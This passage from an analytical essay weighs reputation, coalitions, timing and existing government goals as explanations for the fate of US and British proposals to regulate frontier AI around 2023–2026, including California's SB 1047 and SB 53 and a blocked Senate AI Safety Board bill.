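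A speaker's reputation seems to explain little of this. Musk was more famous than anyone who supported SB 53, yet SB 1047 failed despite his support. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told a congressional hearing in July 2023 that the United States should seek international controls resembling those on nuclear technology, Press Herald reported. His proposal was close to Altman's, and he had an excellent scientific reputation and ran no AI company, but Congress acted on neither man's advice. The British government chose Bengio that autumn to lead an international report on AI safety, so a good reputation may determine whom governments consult even when it doesn't shape their policies.

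Distrust of a speaker can also make people either wary of regulation or more supportive of it. Cornyn is wary of regulation because he suspects large companies want it. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, wanted binding rules because, he argued, companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Curi quotes the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna saying that billionaires cannot be trusted to keep people safe. Someone with this view could distrust Gates and still support compulsory testing.

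A precise text is necessary but not sufficient to pass a law. On the day of the White House meeting, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to approve a bill with most of the details that Gates's essay lacks. The bill would have set up an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards, given the board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release, and required developers to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz blocked the bill by objecting, because Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The outcome therefore does not show how a majority would have voted.

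Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but thought the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department. He also wanted any federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. His Democratic counterpart on the committee, Maria Cantwell, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak. A House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would override state laws on AI development for three years, and it has lost support among Democrats and safety advocates as a result. This dispute over federalism has held up bills regardless of who called for them.

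Several differences could explain why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 asked for less, had an AI company's endorsement, and followed an expert report that Newsom had commissioned after his veto. A new president was also dismantling federal rules by then. Two bills are too few to show which of these differences mattered, or whether modest bills generally do better.

Organised allies probably help, but they are clearly not enough. By September 2026 the supporters of AI rules included rival chief executives, most leading Democrats and some Republicans. Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon spoke at the same conference. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers took the risks seriously despite the president's view. Yet these supporters agreed more on the danger than on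 a bill. A measure on children's internet safety has repeatedly stalled even with support in both parties. Alexander describes Gates as leading a one-person campaign. He has promised to raise AI with lawmakers whenever he visits Washington and to bring more people into the debate, but he has not formed a coalition behind a single text.

Timing is a more plausible explanation for how these requests were received. Warner said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Congress and the White House acted quickly during the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020. During the alarm of September 2026, Trump also went from calling the issue a hoax to hosting a signing. But the result was only a voluntary commitment, and VandeHei and Allen noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal. The midterm elections were approaching, and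 the Senate's Republican whip, John Barrasso, pointed to a crowded schedule. Gates told an Axios conference in December that he hoped AI incidents would make the country "wake up", so he seems to expect another such moment.

Governments' existing goals best explain the record. The Biden administration wanted some oversight and required companies to report large training runs. The Trump administration wanted fewer restrictions and fast competition with China, and the reporting requirement ended. The September commitment let Trump respond to public worry without creating a new regulator. The incident channel with China also served both governments without restricting either.

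This explanation is based on statements made before the 2026 appeals, so it avoids the circularity of inferring what a government wanted from what it did. American officials had rejected central international control of AI a year before Gates published his essay, and Cruz had argued against European-style rules in May 2025. From those statements, someone could have predicted the fate of the appeals fairly well without knowing who would make them.

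Even so, the change from Biden to Trump is one case, and other things changed at the same time. Altman stopped asking for licences, the first shock of ChatGPT wore off, and competition with Chinese companies grew. The next Congress may provide a better test. If it made testing compulsory after a serious incident while Trump still objected, timing and allies would seem more important. If it acted only after he changed his mind, the government's interests would again look decisive.

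A British proposal is closer to Gates's original idea. VandeHei and Allen report that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis has endorsed it. Unlike Gates, Burnham can open negotiations, but he would still need the United States and China to join them.
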